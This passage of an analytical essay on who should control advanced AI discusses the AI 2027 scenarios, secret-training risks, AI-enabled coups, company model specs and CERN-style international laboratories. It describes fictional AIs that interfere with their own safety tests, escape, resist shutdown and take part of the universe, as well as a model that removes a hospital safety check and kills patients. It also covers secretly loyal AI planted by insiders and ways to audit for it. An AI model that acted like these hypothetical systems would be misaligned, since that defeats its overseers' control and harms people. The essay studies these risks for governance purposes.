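OpenBrain cuts off most communication between the copies of Agent-4 and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives the company five times as much expertise and reduces groupthink. The enlarged team soon has enough evidence to convince OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down, although according to a footnote, most people would have been convinced by far less. The team then builds Safer-1, a model that reasons in plain English so that people can follow its thinking. Safer-1 speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and by December the United States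 has lost its lead.

The President restores the lead by merging the American projects. He uses the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives him power over private industry for national defence, to close the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell it most of their chips. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. The heads of the other companies accept this in exchange for positions in the merged project. The merger is the scenario's best argument for concentration, because a company that had used up its lead on safety work could not have caught up so easily by itself.

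However, the leaders in this ending are cautious only once. In December, China wants a mutual slowdown, but the two governments fail to agree on one. In February 2028, the President asks OpenBrain's latest model for advice. It describes three strategies: hold back and let China win, race for total victory, or make a deal that would leave more time for caution. The President chooses to race for victory. By April, the human researchers can no longer keep up with the AIs designing superintelligence, and AIs have written most of the argument that the new system is safe. Some researchers beg for more time but don't get it.

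In this ending, the AI is aligned. AI 2027 acknowledges that the ending makes optimistic technical assumptions, and because of them, a decision that looks a lot like the one in the first ending turns out well. It would be generous to say that the committee has become competent, since it only listened to one warning that the other committee ignored and was then lucky.

### What the committee's rules can restrain

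After the merger, the committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Some are thinking about taking over the world, perhaps by giving the AIs a secret loyalty, but nobody tries it. Some have scruples, while others worry that their allies or the AIs would betray them. The readable reasoning that lets the alignment team spot a misaligned AI would also make a secret loyalty harder to hide.

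The committee adopts several rules:

- The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets out the AI's goals and principles.
- A formal order from the committee outranks an order from any one project leader, which in turn outranks an order from anyone else in the project.
- The AIs should not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
- All members can read the logs of every conversation with the AI, and so can their staff and their AI assistants. (The rule leaves out consumers' conversations, but consumers can't use the strongest models anyway.)

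These rules are sensible, and they would make it hard for one member to plot against the others with a superintelligence's help. But they wouldn't stop the committee from doing something all its members agreed on. A judge, a journalist or a member of Congress outside the committee can't read the logs, and the committee could presumably change the rules.

The 2028 presidential election tests how far the rules protect anyone else. By March, Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world. The committee's members support different candidates, and the open logs prevent them from getting secret advice. Some argue that the sitting government should be able to ask the AI which policies people want, since this would benefit the public too. Others reply that the public would also benefit if the government's opponents could ask. The committee gives both major parties equal access. Some members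 support this on principle. The others expect that Congress, the courts and the public would react badly if the committee picked the winner, and any member could go to the press.

The election is not quite fair, even though the parties have equal access. In May, OpenBrain releases a smaller version of its superintelligence with instructions to improve the public's opinion of AI, and nobody tells the public about the instructions. AI is the main issue of the campaign. The Vice President, who is running on the administration's record, trails badly in March and leads by five points in September. AI 2027 attributes his recovery to a treaty with China, a slower arms build-up and more openness from the administration. These may fully explain it, but a voter in the story could not tell how much of the shift in public opinion came from the AI.

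The Vice President's opponent wants Congress to control the AI instead of an unelected committee. The Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow, and describes the committee as a group of security experts and technocrats. Most voters accept this. Voters can still replace some of the officials on the committee through the election, as long as the committee keeps it fair, but they cannot remove the executives.

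In an appendix, Kokotajlo and his co-authors consider whether the committee ever gives up its power. They think it will eventually have to choose whether to do so, because people will use cheap AI to find out who runs their country and then demand control. They regard both outcomes as plausible. A member who prefers democracy might tell Congress what the others are planning. Congress could do little against a united committee with every AI on its side, but if the committee split, neither faction would have the AIs to itself and Congress would matter again. Control might then pass to Congress and eventually to the public.

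But some members may have no moral objection to keeping power. Others may have broken laws while gaining it, and would fear what a superintelligent investigator could find once they no longer controlled it. The AI could also make keeping power unusually easy, with little risk and no violence. The appendix suggests that the members would probably have settled this struggle among themselves as early as 2028, without the public noticing.

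According to the appendix, a committee that let people use only AIs that hid the committee's power would also already be subverting democracy. Yet in the main story, everyone in 2029 has a superintelligent adviser on their phone that tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics". The story does not specify those topics, but if they include the committee, the hopeful ending fails by the appendix's standard.

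### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Soon after the scenario came out, Kokotajlo published *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025), an essay he had kept in draft for about a year. He estimated that companies announced a new capability three to nine months after developing it, and he expected the first AGI project to stay silent for longer because its leaders would fear a public backlash, competitors speeding up, and a government order to stop. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding.

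A few dozen people would then have to find out whether the AI was safe, and a similarly small group of company leaders and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks this group would most likely end up with a misaligned AI that it believed to be aligned. If the AI were aligned, the group would have unprecedented power. Its members might intend to hand that power back, then worry about being put on trial for risks they had taken earlier, and ask the AI how to avoid a trial.

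He expects company leaders to bring in the White House even if they don't care about the public, because a President who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down. A President who already knew, and had agreed to help keep the technology from China, would see the whistleblower as a traitor. The President would also lack the expertise to check the company's safety argument, and would hesitate to consult outsiders who might leak. So the government can join a secret project without making it much more accountable. Aschenbrenner's Project has the same problem, since it would be at least as secret.

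Kokotajlo used to think that openness would start a race, which somebody careless or ruthless would win, and that the best protection was for good people to get to AGI first. He came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China would find out whatever the American public knew. He also now expects even good people to be tempted to abuse this much power.

He doesn't want companies to publish their models' weights, because terrorists could use them. He wants chief executives to promise not to train AGI in secret, and companies or regulators to make this impossible. A company would have to publish its best internal results once its models reached agreed scores on certain tests. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it used internally. It would also publish its case that it was not endangering the public, and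 let its employees criticise that case without asking permission.

Kokotajlo expects these measures to bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the safety problem. He is less sure of the measures than of his diagnosis, and he concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions. Outsiders would see much more but gain no power to overrule that group.

Openness might also help other American companies, which can't spy the way a state can. They wouldn't learn much about building a better model from test scores and safety arguments. Access for ten thousand researchers would give away more, because competitors can learn a good deal from a model by using it.

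The second ending of AI 2027 illustrates Kokotajlo's argument well. A few dozen outsiders settle a question that ten insiders could not, and they get the chance only because somebody broke the rules. Kokotajlo helped write the scenario, so it adds no evidence for his view.

### Three companies instead of one

By the start of 2026, several American companies were close to the lead, so the AI Futures Project published a variant of the scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In it, two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind OpenBrain.

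Competition for customers and investors makes all three companies release powerful models sooner. One of NeuroMorph's models updates the software that dispenses medicine in a hospital network and removes a safety check to make it faster, and four patients die. The deaths turn the public, already angry about unemployment, against the companies. Congress makes them hand over their model weights for national security tests and spends $1.5 billion on research into understanding and controlling AI. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%. Elaris, which markets itself as reliable, uses 7%, and OpenBrain uses 3%.

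When the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model to test each other, which he couldn't do in the original story. Agent-4 interferes with the tests and the results are ambiguous, but officials conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and the President has it shut down. Shutting down the leading model is easier to accept when another American company has one almost as good.

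This Agent-4 resists. Copies of it escape, and more than a dozen governments start to use them. The world comes close to war before the AIs negotiate a settlement. The settlement gives humanity Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe, and the remainder goes to Agent-4 and its Chinese ally.

Diffusion does not last in this scenario either. Elaris takes over NeuroMorph in October 2027, and in November the President transfers most of OpenBrain's chips to Elaris. Officials and company leaders again make up the new Oversight Committee, but this one offers America's closest allies a vote on a few of the most important decisions, including any that might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. The vote is a real check from outside the country, though the allies get it only because the United States needs their help against Agent-4.

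It is hard to say how much of the better outcome comes from having three companies, because the variant also assumes that alignment is slightly easier, the government is more competent, and AIs are better at persuasion. Its author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. He believes that a close race makes catastrophe more likely by drawing computing power away from safety. He gave this little weight in the story because OpenBrain spends only 3% on alignment even when it is far ahead, so competition could not reduce that spending much. Close competitors could do much more damage if the leading company were careful.

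He is unsure whether a greater variety of AIs is good or bad. To illustrate why, suppose each company has a 30% chance of aligning its AI. With one company, the chance of a misaligned AI is 70%. With three companies whose chances are independent, the chance that at least one AI is aligned rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, but the chance that at least one is misaligned also rises, to 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. Both increases are smaller if the companies use similar methods, because they will then tend to succeed or fail together. Diffusion then helps only if an aligned AI can contain a misaligned one. The aligned AI has the advantage of truth and, with luck, the support of most people, but the misaligned one can break laws and hurt people without permission.

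Kokotajlo found the variant's diplomacy a little too fast and too optimistic, although he has seen similar things happen in the team's war games. He also admitted a flaw in the original slowdown ending: Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down, but he thinks it would probably fight back. If so, a vote to slow down in October 2027 may already be too late, and a competent leader would have to act before the evidence was strong enough to leak.

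### Doubts about the cast

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), researcher Max Harms writes that his best guess, as in the scenario, is that humanity loses control, mostly in 2028. But he doubts that one company would stay clearly ahead. He argues that ideas spread through published results, espionage and conversations at parties, whatever agreements people have signed, and notes that OpenAI once had a clear lead that it no longer has. In a reply, a member of the scenario's team conceded that the race was closer than they had realised. They still thought it reasonable to guess that one company would be a couple of months ahead in a few years, since an unusually close race tends to return to a more typical gap.

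The scenario and Harms could both be right about different periods. Ideas leak now because thousands of people know them and change jobs. In the scenario, AIs do most of the research by mid-2027, the government taps employees' phones, and far fewer people have secrets to leak. A leader could keep its secrets much better under those conditions. But it would have to reach that stage with a lead, and Harms's examples are evidence against that part of the scenario.

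In an exchange published as *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the critic SE Gyges reads the scenario as a version of an OpenAI business plan in which the government liquidates the competition. A commenter answers that the merged project would probably take in the other companies' researchers. Gyges replies that this makes it an even better deal for OpenAI, which would get the staff as well as the hardware. His reading is unconvincing as a guess about motives, because Kokotajlo left OpenAI and his story shows the company that resembles it destroying the world or nearly doing so. It is more convincing as a warning about how people might use the story, since an executive could quote the second ending to argue that safety requires the government to close down his competitors.

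The Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings because DeepCent has few alignment experts and settles for a method that won't slow it down. An American victory and a safe outcome therefore always coincide, and the committee never has to decide what to do about a rival whose AI is safe.

People disagree about how late the government would step in. Aschenbrenner expects officials to take charge well before the intelligence explosion. A reader who commented on the 2026 variant expects them to ignore AI until it is too late, and doubts that four deaths in a hospital would hold anyone's attention for more than a day. AI 2027 falls between these views, with officials who learn about the models early, get nervous in the summer, and act when a newspaper forces them to. That seems a fair guess about a government that relies on the company for its information. The timing also affects the outcome, because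 by October the committee depends on OpenBrain's staff and AI for nearly everything it knows.

The well-behaved committee is the most doubtful choice of leader in AI 2027, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't defend it as likely. They wrote the first ending by asking what seemed most plausible. For the second, the slowdown ending, they started from the same point and asked what would most likely leave humans in control, which nearly required a committee that behaves tolerably. They endorse slowing down over racing but reject many of the other choices in both endings. They say the good result takes luck, hard technical work and "virtuous people winning power struggles". Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that the slowdown ending was a "terrifying path" and not something to aim for. His team's recommendation, AI 2040, would slow development for years instead of months so that,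 as Axios' *First look* (2026) put it, the world is ready when superintelligence comes.

AI 2027 says that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending. But most people its team has talked to at the leading companies don't expect to need a slowdown, so the real plan would be closer to the first ending, with the hope that the AI turns out to be aligned from the start. The team invites the companies to write their own scenario, perhaps ten pages long, showing what success would look like.

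## Seizure of power by the people who run the leading project

In *AI 2027*, fear of betrayal helps keep members of the Oversight Committee from seizing power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how one person or a very small group could use AI to seize power without many allies, even in an established democracy.

Rulers have always needed other people to fire the guns, collect the taxes and keep the power stations running, and they fall if enough of those people refuse. The men who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 included the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, and on paper they commanded nearly every armed unit in the country. But their special forces would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed on its third day. If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, whoever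 controlled it could ignore such refusals, and this check on rulers would disappear without any change in the law.

### How AI could replace accomplices

The simplest danger is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. A head of government is well placed to get it. Armies already obey a commander-in-chief, so a defence ministry that bought autonomous weapons would naturally have them do the same. AI that chose whom to audit or prosecute might also answer to the executive. Each purchase could be made openly, as a sensible way to save money. A court ruling against the president would achieve little if the officers who enforced it were machines under his command.

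A chief executive has no army, and no government would knowingly buy weapons that obeyed their manufacturer, so AIs that were openly loyal to him would mainly give him a workforce that never objects. In AI 2027, someone leaks a memo to the press. Loyal AI staff would never do that, and they couldn't threaten to resign.

To take control of an army, a company's chief executive would need AI that was secretly loyal to him. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company building military robots that pass every security test and carry out a coup once the armed forces have deployed them. A chief executive is better placed to arrange this than a head of government because his company trains the AI. He would need a few skilled accomplices at first, but perhaps none after AI had taken over most of the research, since a secretly loyal AI could build the same loyalty into its successors. A head of government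 has less need for secrecy and would usually need the developers' help to create a secret loyalty. But if the law required government AI to put the constitution first, a secret loyalty would let him appear to comply.

The third risk is exclusive access to AI that is better than any human at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or breaking into computers. A chief executive can get this access by keeping the best model inside the company. A head of government would have to get the model from a company, perhaps through a secret contract or emergency powers, and could then use it to plan against a legislature and courts that had only the public version, or no model.

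The leading project's closeness to the government matters because a president and a chief executive who worked together would each supply what the other lacked. The president has lawful command of the army and can keep investigators away, while the chief executive controls what the AI learns.

### One Western project or several

Hadshar and Davidson wrote their note on centralising Western AGI development a few months before the paper on coups. They compare one project with several on racing, security and concentration of power, and reach a firm view only on concentration of power.

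A merger might not end racing even within the West, since teams inside the merged project could still compete. Hadshar and Davidson can't tell whether merging would increase or shrink the American lead over China, so they don't count a longer lead as a reliable benefit. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could cancel the gain from pooled chips, and China might try to delay the American project by blockading Taiwan, where companies make most of the world's advanced chips.

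With no Western rivals, a merged project could more easily hide a secret loyalty and keep its best models to itself. It would also be closer to the White House. As Hadshar and Davidson point out, there is only one President, and he can involve himself more deeply in one project than in five.

Rules could offset some of this. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. It could forbid the project to lobby, buy advertising or invest in the media. One version would confine the project to safety tests and the first and most expensive stage of training, and make it share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. But Hadshar and Davidson regard all such rules as weaker than competition. A monopoly that stopped sharing its models would not lose customers to a rival, as a company that stopped selling good products would. It would only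 have broken a policy, and the people who made the policy could change it.

This is the main reason they tentatively oppose centralising. Their firmest advice is that nobody should be confident centralising would be good. They also think how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects.

The conclusion relies a good deal on the US government. Hadshar and Davidson expect it to be able and willing to protect several companies from spies, and think it could feasibly regulate the worst effects of racing between them. They admit that a good version of either arrangement, one Project or several companies, probably depends on the government doing its job well. So a reader who thinks the government is too incompetent to run the Project can't simply prefer several companies, because the same officials would have to regulate them.

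Having several companies develop advanced AI would also restrain an ambitious chief executive more than it would restrain a president. The chief executive would face rivals with similar AI and a government with an army, while the president would face companies that depend on his administration for contracts, permits and protection from spies. Those companies could still refuse him, and he would have to win over or coerce several of them instead of one, but a company with a large defence contract might soon give in.

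Hadshar and Davidson also argue that economics won't force a merger. Training costs may leave room for only a few projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the revenue and both profit. To stop the leader from getting too far ahead, a government could require it to offer cheap access to models close to its best. The government could also require it to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power (a measure that also counts better algorithms). The leader would still be enormously powerful, but others could use these models to resist it.

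### What if one of them leaks?

The strongest counterargument is that a thief needs to rob only one company. If each of five companies has an independent 10% chance of having its best model's weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A single project with a 30% chance of theft would be safer, even though it would be three times as likely to be robbed as any one of the five.

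People who steal the weights may also be worse than anyone in charge of an American project. A president who wanted to abuse AI would have to deal with elections, judges and a free press, at least at first, while a dictator who stole the same weights would not. A terrorist group might want the weights only for help with a biological weapon. Anyone who opposes centralising because it could produce a tyrant therefore has to consider that diffusion could also arm tyrants. A leak would end the leading project's exclusive access, but the harm would far outweigh that benefit if the AI could help design a pandemic.

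Hadshar and Davidson list security first among the reasons they might be wrong, and say they aren't experts on it. They accept that, other things being equal, one project would be more secure, because it would have fewer systems to defend and the best government protection. But it would also attract more serious attacks, and sooner. If it grew larger than all the separate projects combined, it would have more people and buildings to protect. With separate projects, the government could set a high security standard for every company, and the profits from AGI would give each a strong reason to meet it.

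Hadshar and Davidson expect that merging AI projects into one would do more to limit the spread of dangerous AI in general than to prevent Chinese theft. They reason that better defences keep out criminals and weaker states, but China is among the most capable attackers, and a merger would increase its motive to steal. If they are right, the security argument for one project applies most strongly to terrorists and small dictatorships, whereas Aschenbrenner applies it mainly to China.

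How far the risk of leaks justifies concentration depends on what a stolen model can do. It would justify a lot of concentration if a single copy were enough to kill millions of people, but less if defenders with similar AI could block most attacks, because a leak would then be serious but survivable.

### Rules that could stop an insider

The first remedy Davidson and colleagues propose, for both companies and governments, is that no single person should decide what the AI learns to obey. A company could require its board and an outside body to approve any change to the document it trains its models on. For military AI, a legislature could approve the rules along with the defence ministry. The leading companies haven't bound themselves in this way. OpenAI writes its Model Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model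 Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic does not address who has to approve changes to its equivalent document. He thinks it is much too early to make that document hard to amend, since it will need many corrections. That is a fair point, but a company could require a second party's approval without making corrections difficult.

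Another remedy is to audit models for secret loyalties. Auditors can test how a model behaves when a particular person appears to be giving the orders, or search its training data for examples that favour someone. Since nobody can reliably read a model's loyalties from its weights, auditors may learn more from records of who changed the training process than from tests of the finished model. They have to begin early, because once AI does most of the research, they may be relying on secretly loyal systems to help with the audit.

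The government could also share its AI among its branches. A legislature with a model as capable as the president's could use it to examine his emergency orders or check whether a new surveillance system did what he claimed. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's AI can't give anyone control of a whole army. A merged national project could not offer this protection because it would be the only supplier. Wider access gives spies more targets, although a legislature can use a model on guarded servers without holding a copy of the weights.

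The remedy closest to the old check is AI that refuses unlawful orders, as a good soldier should. It would work best against a company's chief executive, whose coup would be illegal from the first step. A head of government, however, can lawfully declare an emergency, replace officials with loyalists and ask a friendly legislature to postpone an election. An AI that only checked whether each order was legal might help him at every stage. To stop him, it would have to judge whether a lawful step was part of an illegitimate seizure of power, and many people would be uneasy about leaving that judgement to a machine.

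### What the companies tell their AI to refuse

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its model Claude, asks Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that seizures of power have traditionally needed. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a *California Law Review* article, quotes the constitution's comparison with a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. Under the constitution, Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself."

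Customers can change much of Claude's default behavior, but a few hard constraints apply whatever the instructions. One forbids helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. In less flagrant cases, Claude has to weigh benefits against harms, and the values it considers include the rule of law and political freedom. It judges whether a use of power is legitimate by asking whether the process is fair, whether courts or elections can still check the result, and whether people are acting openly.

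These instructions are explicit, but they restrain Anthropic's leaders less than its customers. The constitution also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, including shutdown and retraining. Claude may refuse to take part in a plot, but it shouldn't use deception or sabotage to keep its values. A plotter who controlled the training could therefore retrain Claude to remove its objection and try again. Anthropic has a good reason for this choice, since an AI that fought its makers whenever it thought them illegitimate would be very dangerous if its judgement were poor. The constitution covers only the models on general release, and Anthropic has some specialised models that don't fully fit it. A writer for Lawfare argues that treating Claude as a good person hides the fact that power lies with the company that builds the model and sells access to it.

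OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) addresses the subject by prohibiting particular abuses. Its red lines rule out using OpenAI's models for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation, or to erode civic participation. They also require that humanity stay in control of how AI behaves. Mowshowitz (2026) compared that version with the one of October 2026 in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged. They would cover much of what a would-be dictator might ask for, but a quiet transfer of authority from a legislature to a president might not obviously cross any of them.

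Some of the newer rules would also hinder a plotter. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's models should flag signs that somebody has compromised their oversight, and should not get around a prohibition by delegating the task. They should also treat the side effects of their actions as real even when someone describes the task as a simulation, which would make it harder for a plotter to pass off a coup as a drill. The highest-ranking instructions come only from the Spec, so an executive can't outrank it by typing an order, though he could try to have it rewritten.

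OpenAI is more wary than Anthropic of letting the AI judge its users' purposes. Its models may warn people about consequences, but should not replace people's decisions with their own view of what those people really want. Mowshowitz quotes a line applying the same approach to instructions from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) opposes control of AI by a few people and explains why the company's models don't choose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's idea of the social good. This limits OpenAI's influence over everyone who uses the AI, but it could also give the model less reason to refuse a powerful user who breaks no specific rule.

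OpenAI describes its Model Spec as partly a target and does not claim that its models already follow it perfectly. Anthropic also has difficulty getting its models to follow its published rules fully. Even so, published rules give employees and outside researchers something to test a model against, and a company that secretly trained a model to have different loyalties would have to deceive its own staff.

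### Rule by a person or by an AI

How to weigh a leader's accountability against their competence depends on which would be worse, a takeover by a person or one by a misaligned AI. If AI takeover were much worse, it could make sense to accept a less accountable leader who was better at keeping AI under control.

A human dictator would probably want people to survive and would share at least some ordinary human values. He might have children, care about his reputation, or grow more generous once he felt secure. A misaligned AI could have goals that don't include people, as in the first ending of AI 2027.

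But people who seize power are likely to be more ruthless than most, and some would enjoy taking revenge. Companies at least try to train their AI to be decent, and a misaligned AI might keep part of that training. A dictator's death might not end the regime, since obedient AI could preserve it and its founder's wishes indefinitely. These are guesses, because nobody has observed a person or an AI with that much power, though the guess that a person would leave more people alive than a misaligned AI would seems safer than the others.

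The case for merging projects depends partly on how bad a human seizure of power would be compared with an AI takeover. Suppose a merger would cut the chance of AI takeover by two percentage points, from 10% to 8%, and raise the chance of a human seizure of power by three, from 2% to 5%. The merger would be worthwhile only if a human seizure were less than two-thirds as bad as an AI takeover. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to reduce the risk of AI takeover only slightly, and they put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do. Both beliefs make them more willing to oppose a merger. Kokotajlo thinks AI takeover is much more likely, but he also objects to monopoly because he expects a small, secretive group to misjudge its AI.

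The two dangers also overlap. In an online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one commenter agrees that a successful human coup would be some evidence that alignment had worked, because the AI handed power to the person who asked for it, but argues that an attempted coup would make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take over. The plotter has to trust the AI with weapons and computer systems, and can't easily have other people supervise it while he is trying to escape their control. Suppose the merger adds three percentage points of coup risk, and in one of those points the AI keeps power for itself. The merger would then reduce AI takeover by only one point and add two points of human rule, so it would be worthwhile only if a human seizure were less than half as bad as an AI takeover. Even someone who fears only misaligned AI therefore has a reason to want a leader whom other people can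 stop.

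## An international laboratory modelled on CERN

Proposals for a "CERN for AI" would put a group of governments in charge of one laboratory. Each government could see what the others were doing and object, which is meant to ensure that whoever leads AI development can be stopped. CERN is an attractive model because European countries that had recently been at war built it together, and it still works seventy years later.

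But plans with this name take opposite positions on whether to concentrate AI development. In some, countries pool money, chips and researchers in a laboratory that works alongside private companies, which adds one more developer. In others, no one outside the laboratory may build the most advanced AI anywhere in the world.

### How CERN is governed

The physicist Louis de Broglie called for a shared European laboratory in December 1949, and the convention that founded CERN took effect in September 1954 with twelve member states. Slovenia became the 25th member in 2025. Each member has one vote on the Council that governs CERN. Most decisions need a simple majority, but appointing the Director-General takes two-thirds, and admitting a new member takes unanimity. Contributions depend on national income and total about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year. Germany, Britain, France and Italy pay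 more than half of this and have four of the 25 votes.

The convention says CERN shall have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results generally available. In 1993 CERN gave away the software for the World Wide Web, which one of its employees had invented.

CERN does excellent science, but it works slowly. The Council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the first protons collided there in 2009, after an electrical fault had delayed the project by more than a year. In 2012 two teams, ATLAS and CMS, announced that they had found the Higgs boson. Each team had its own detector so that it could check the other's result. A single laboratory can therefore keep some of the rivalry that people fear losing when AI projects merge.

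CERN's members have quarrelled mostly about money and sites. In 1968 Britain refused to help pay for a new accelerator, while several other countries wanted to host it. The Council didn't approve it until 1971. A more serious political break came in November 2024, when CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia over the invasion of Ukraine. Russia had never been a member, but several hundred scientists from its institutes had worked on CERN's experiments, which continued without most of them.

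### Laboratories that would share the field

The most modest proposals would have the laboratory do safety research rather than lead AI development. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues describe an AI Safety Project that would bring together leading researchers and give them computing power and advanced models. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research*, wants an international body to study AI's risks and looks to CERN for lessons on how to run it. Such a laboratory could warn a careless company or government but would have no power to stop it.

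In the title of his Chatham House essay, Elliot Jones asks what an international AI research organisation might address (in *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance*, Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024). Membership, votes and secrecy all depend on the answer. A laboratory that tests models for danger would want as many members as it could get, while one that builds the most capable AI has reason to admit few. Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, supports a CERN for AI in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, but thinks the main obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and countries.

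*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out a detailed plan for a European laboratory to build general-purpose AI that people can trust. Its first members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. More countries could join later at a lower tier, without access to sensitive technology. Member governments would keep final control through a Member Representative Board. Two independent boards of experts would give public feedback, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on how it scaled up and released its models.

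The plan borrows less from CERN than its title suggests. It takes its research structure from ARPA, the American defence research agency, which gives programme directors wide freedom to choose what to fund. The laboratory's programme directors would fund work at universities and companies, while in-house teams would handle projects that need close collaboration and tighter security. Legally, the laboratory would be a Joint Undertaking, a form that already exists in EU law, so it would not need a new treaty.

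Petropoulos and colleagues estimate the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, or €10–12 billion a year, which is eight or nine times what CERN's members pay annually. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, but they argue that the richest player doesn't automatically win. They point to DeepSeek, which had done well with comparatively little money, partly because progress had come to depend less on imitating human text and more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, however, predicts that a new laboratory would stay two or three generations behind unless everyone else paused.

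If that is right, the laboratory's good judgement would matter less than its supporters hope, because someone else would face the dangerous decisions first. The laboratory would also be under some commercial pressure, since part of its money would come from private partners, licensing its technology and renting out its computers.

### The only laboratory allowed

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a treaty that would give one international laboratory a monopoly on advanced AI. The treaty would be open to every country, and the United States and China might champion it. Other developers could still build narrow systems, for instance to read medical scans or detect fraud.

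The treaty would enforce the monopoly by limiting computing power. Members would forbid anyone else to train a model with more than a set amount of computation, and the paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ operations. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4, the leading model at the time, took about twenty times as much. Cloud companies would have to block larger training runs, and members would check each other's enforcement. Members would also track advanced chips and refuse to sell them to countries that stayed out of the treaty or broke it.

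Researchers at the laboratory would first try to match the abilities of existing models with designs they could prove safe, and then slowly build something more capable. If they couldn't prove a design safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Aschenbrenner's Project would need a long lead before it could pause, but MAGIC could pause for years as long as the ban held. Its competence would come less from the quality of its staff than from the absence of competitors.

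The site would have no connection to the internet and might be in a neutral country such as Singapore. Staff would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives, and face prison for leaking. They would also have to promise not to work on similar projects after leaving.

MAGIC could publish much less than CERN does. If its researchers found a way to get the same ability from a smaller and more predictable model, somebody outside could apply the method to the largest existing model and make it far more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want the laboratory to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. Members would receive the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries such as new medical treatments.

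The paper cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that such secrecy is possible. But spies gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, came to Los Alamos with the British mission, and the Americans had relied on Britain's assurance that he was not a security risk. A laboratory with staff from dozens of countries would have to rely on many such assurances.

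*Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, promises democratic oversight of dangerous AI. But Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rules and don't say who would decide that a system was safe enough to extend. They also accept that security may require broad participation in the ban but narrow participation in the most advanced research. In that case, most member governments would monitor one another's data centres but see little of the laboratory, where accountability matters most because the dangerous AI would be there.

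| | CERN | *Building CERN for AI* | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | 25 states, nearly all European | EU and EEA states with trusted partners; lower tiers later | Any state that signs the treaty |
| **Who decides** | Council, one vote per state | Member governments, with two expert boards giving public feedback | No voting rules |
| **Monopoly** | None | None | Yes, by a worldwide ban on large training runs |
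| **Secrecy** | Publishes its results | Works openly with outsiders; keeps sensitive technology from lower tiers | Isolated site; vets research before sharing it |

*A Narrow Path* (2024), which Miotti co-wrote, proposes that governments first adopt measures to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, then set up international institutions to keep those measures stable. The plan includes an international laboratory called GUARD. One online commenter described the plan as a kind of Manhattan Project for intelligence with a ban on competitors, and suggested that industry might accept it more readily if GUARD could sell shares and subscriptions. That might win some support, but shareholders would want GUARD to have something to sell, and the point of giving the laboratory a monopoly is that it does not have to hurry.

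### The laboratory that seven countries have launched

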